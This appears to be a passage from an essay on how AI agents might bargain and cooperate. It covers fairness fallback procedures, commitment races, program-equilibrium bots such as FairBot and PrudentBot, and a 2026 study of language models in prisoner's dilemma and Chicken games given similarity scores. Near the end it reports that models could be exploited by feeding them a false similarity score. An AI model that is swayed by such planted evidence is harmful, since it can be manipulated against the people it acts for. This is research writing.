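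Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when people disagree about fairness. You start with the outcome you consider fair, say 100 for each side. If the other side won't accept it, you offer fallback outcomes that are worse for you and slightly worse for them, such as 98 for you and 99 for them, then 96 and 98. They do the same from the outcome they consider fair. Unless one of you has a very skewed idea of fairness, you will agree on an outcome that is wasteful but much better than a fight. Neither of you gains by holding a more self-serving view of what is fair, because every concession also leaves the side receiving it a little worse off.

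Getting both sides to take part in the procedure is difficult. DiGiovanni imagines two artificial intelligences, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy expects Friendly to back down without a fight and wouldn't much mind a fight anyway. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear the worst outcome and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins. But Friendly would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder than proving what it will do.

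Agents could also agree that commitments become binding only after a delay, so that anyone who notices that two commitments conflict can withdraw their own. But near the deadline, each would want the other to withdraw, and they would be playing Chicken again.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that you can easily resist an opponent's influence by committing before you simulate them. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed solution could prevent a disaster if both sides race to commit and their demands overlap slightly.

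### Programs that read each other's code

The condition in a conditional commitment is only useful if each side can check it. Program games make this possible. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an act. The usual example is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each program cooperates or defects. The payoffs are the ones used earlier for constrained maximizers: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

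The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and a player who switched to another program would get at most 1. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this equilibrium is very fragile. If one player adds a harmless comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both defect.

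Agents can cooperate this way without following FDT or EDT. DiGiovanni notes that a CDT agent can submit such a program too, because the code has an ordinary causal effect on the opponent's program, which reads it and responds.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can cooperate without having identical code. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof in standard arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

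When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate. This isn't obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both could also defect. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S.

1. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If the statement is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement is true.
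3. Arithmetic can prove step 2, because it follows from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove the statement.
5. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Two FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against such a program, because that requires knowing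 that no false proof of cooperation exists.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind. Proofs also can't determine who should swerve in Chicken, because they let two programs reach an outcome both prefer but don't help them agree on one when their preferences conflict.

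### Repairing the proof search

A real program can't search forever, so a practical FairBot defects if it finds no proof within a set length limit. If the limit is high enough, it still cooperates with itself, by a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. But transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (2026), dislikes making defection the result of a failed search. FairBot would also cooperate with everyone if arithmetic were inconsistent, because everything would then be provable.

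Alternatively, a program can search for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time, and act on the first proof it finds. The first attempt, posted on November 28, 2026, failed. The program would cooperate if it first proved that a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists, and defect if it first found a proof of its own cooperation. It cooperates with a copy of itself, but it can't find the proof that would make it defect unless arithmetic is inconsistent, so it never defects and runs forever against an unconditional defector.

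In a second version, which transhumanist_atom_understander posted on December 3, the program instead defects if it can prove that a proof of its opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own defection. This is the program described earlier as a way to cooperate without evaluating counterfactuals. Unlike the first version, it stops and defects against an unconditional defector. transhumanist_atom_understander found the two conditions by a brute-force search and has no rationale for them, so it is hard to say how well the approach would extend to other games. Such a program still runs forever if it finds neither proof.

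### Proving and simulating

A program can run its opponent's code and copy the result. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects, but two programs that both use this method will run each other without end. A program can avoid this by proving what its opponent will do without running it.

A simulator can also avoid the regress by sometimes acting without simulating its opponent. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies it. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies this, so both players always cooperate and get 2. A player who switched to always defecting would get 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 on average. The program's small disadvantage is that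 an unconditional defector exploits it 5% of the time.

This simulator can also cooperate with FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, the simulator is certain to cooperate, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can then prove that the simulator will cooperate, just as it does with another FairBot.

### Telling language models how similar they are

Two agents may know that they tend to make similar decisions without being able to read each other's code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models use such information. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above and told each model to maximize its own points. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and that the other agent had the same information. X ranged from 0 to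 100 in steps of 10. In one further condition the prompt gave no score, and in another it didn't mention similarity. Each model gave ten responses per condition.

If the other agent does the same as you with probability X and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so EDT recommends cooperating when X is above 50%. CDT recommends defecting whatever X is.

| Model | How often it cooperated |
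|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0% similarity, always at 100%; reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never, at any level |
| GPT-4o | Sometimes, at every level, with a slow increase |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly for selfish reasons and hardly ever to maximize the total payoff. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defecting is dominant, so two agents who reason alike will both defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes made the same argument and sometimes calculated that at 80% similarity, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. This calculation assumes that an agent who doesn't act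 as you do will do the opposite, which raises the threshold for cooperating from 50% to 75%.

Kundu and colleagues then varied the setup with five of the models. When they increased the benefits of cooperation (in one version, the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 and the threshold fell to 20%), Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. The wording mattered too. When the prompt described the agents as a certain percentage "different", Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

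They also tested Chicken, with the same payoffs as above. Without a similarity score, the models generally swerved 90% of the time, as in the equilibrium. Most scores made them swerve more often. At 0% similarity, however, Gemini swerved only 70% of the time and Gemma never did. One rationale is that a completely different driver will do the opposite of whatever you do, so it is safe to go straight, but two drivers who both reason this way will crash.

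A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other agent will do in this game. The models were poor at judging this. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests, including questions about morality, personality and Newcomb-like problems. Two of the tests compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized these scores as noise, but when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Others might therefore be able to exploit a model by giving it a false score.

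In a final test, the models played each other using similarity scores calculated from their actual answers. They earned an average of 1.73 points out of 2 when the scores were based on moral questions, and 1.02 when they were based on a very difficult exam, on which their answers often differed. When the models instead read each other's exam answers and reasoning and estimated the similarity themselves, they judged each other to be much more alike than their answers were, and the average rose to 1.62.

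Kundu and colleagues chose mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may respond differently. They cite an Anthropic evaluation that found more capable models tend to view EDT more favorably. Such models might be more willing to cooperate with agents like themselves, but they might also be more careful about where a similarity score comes from.
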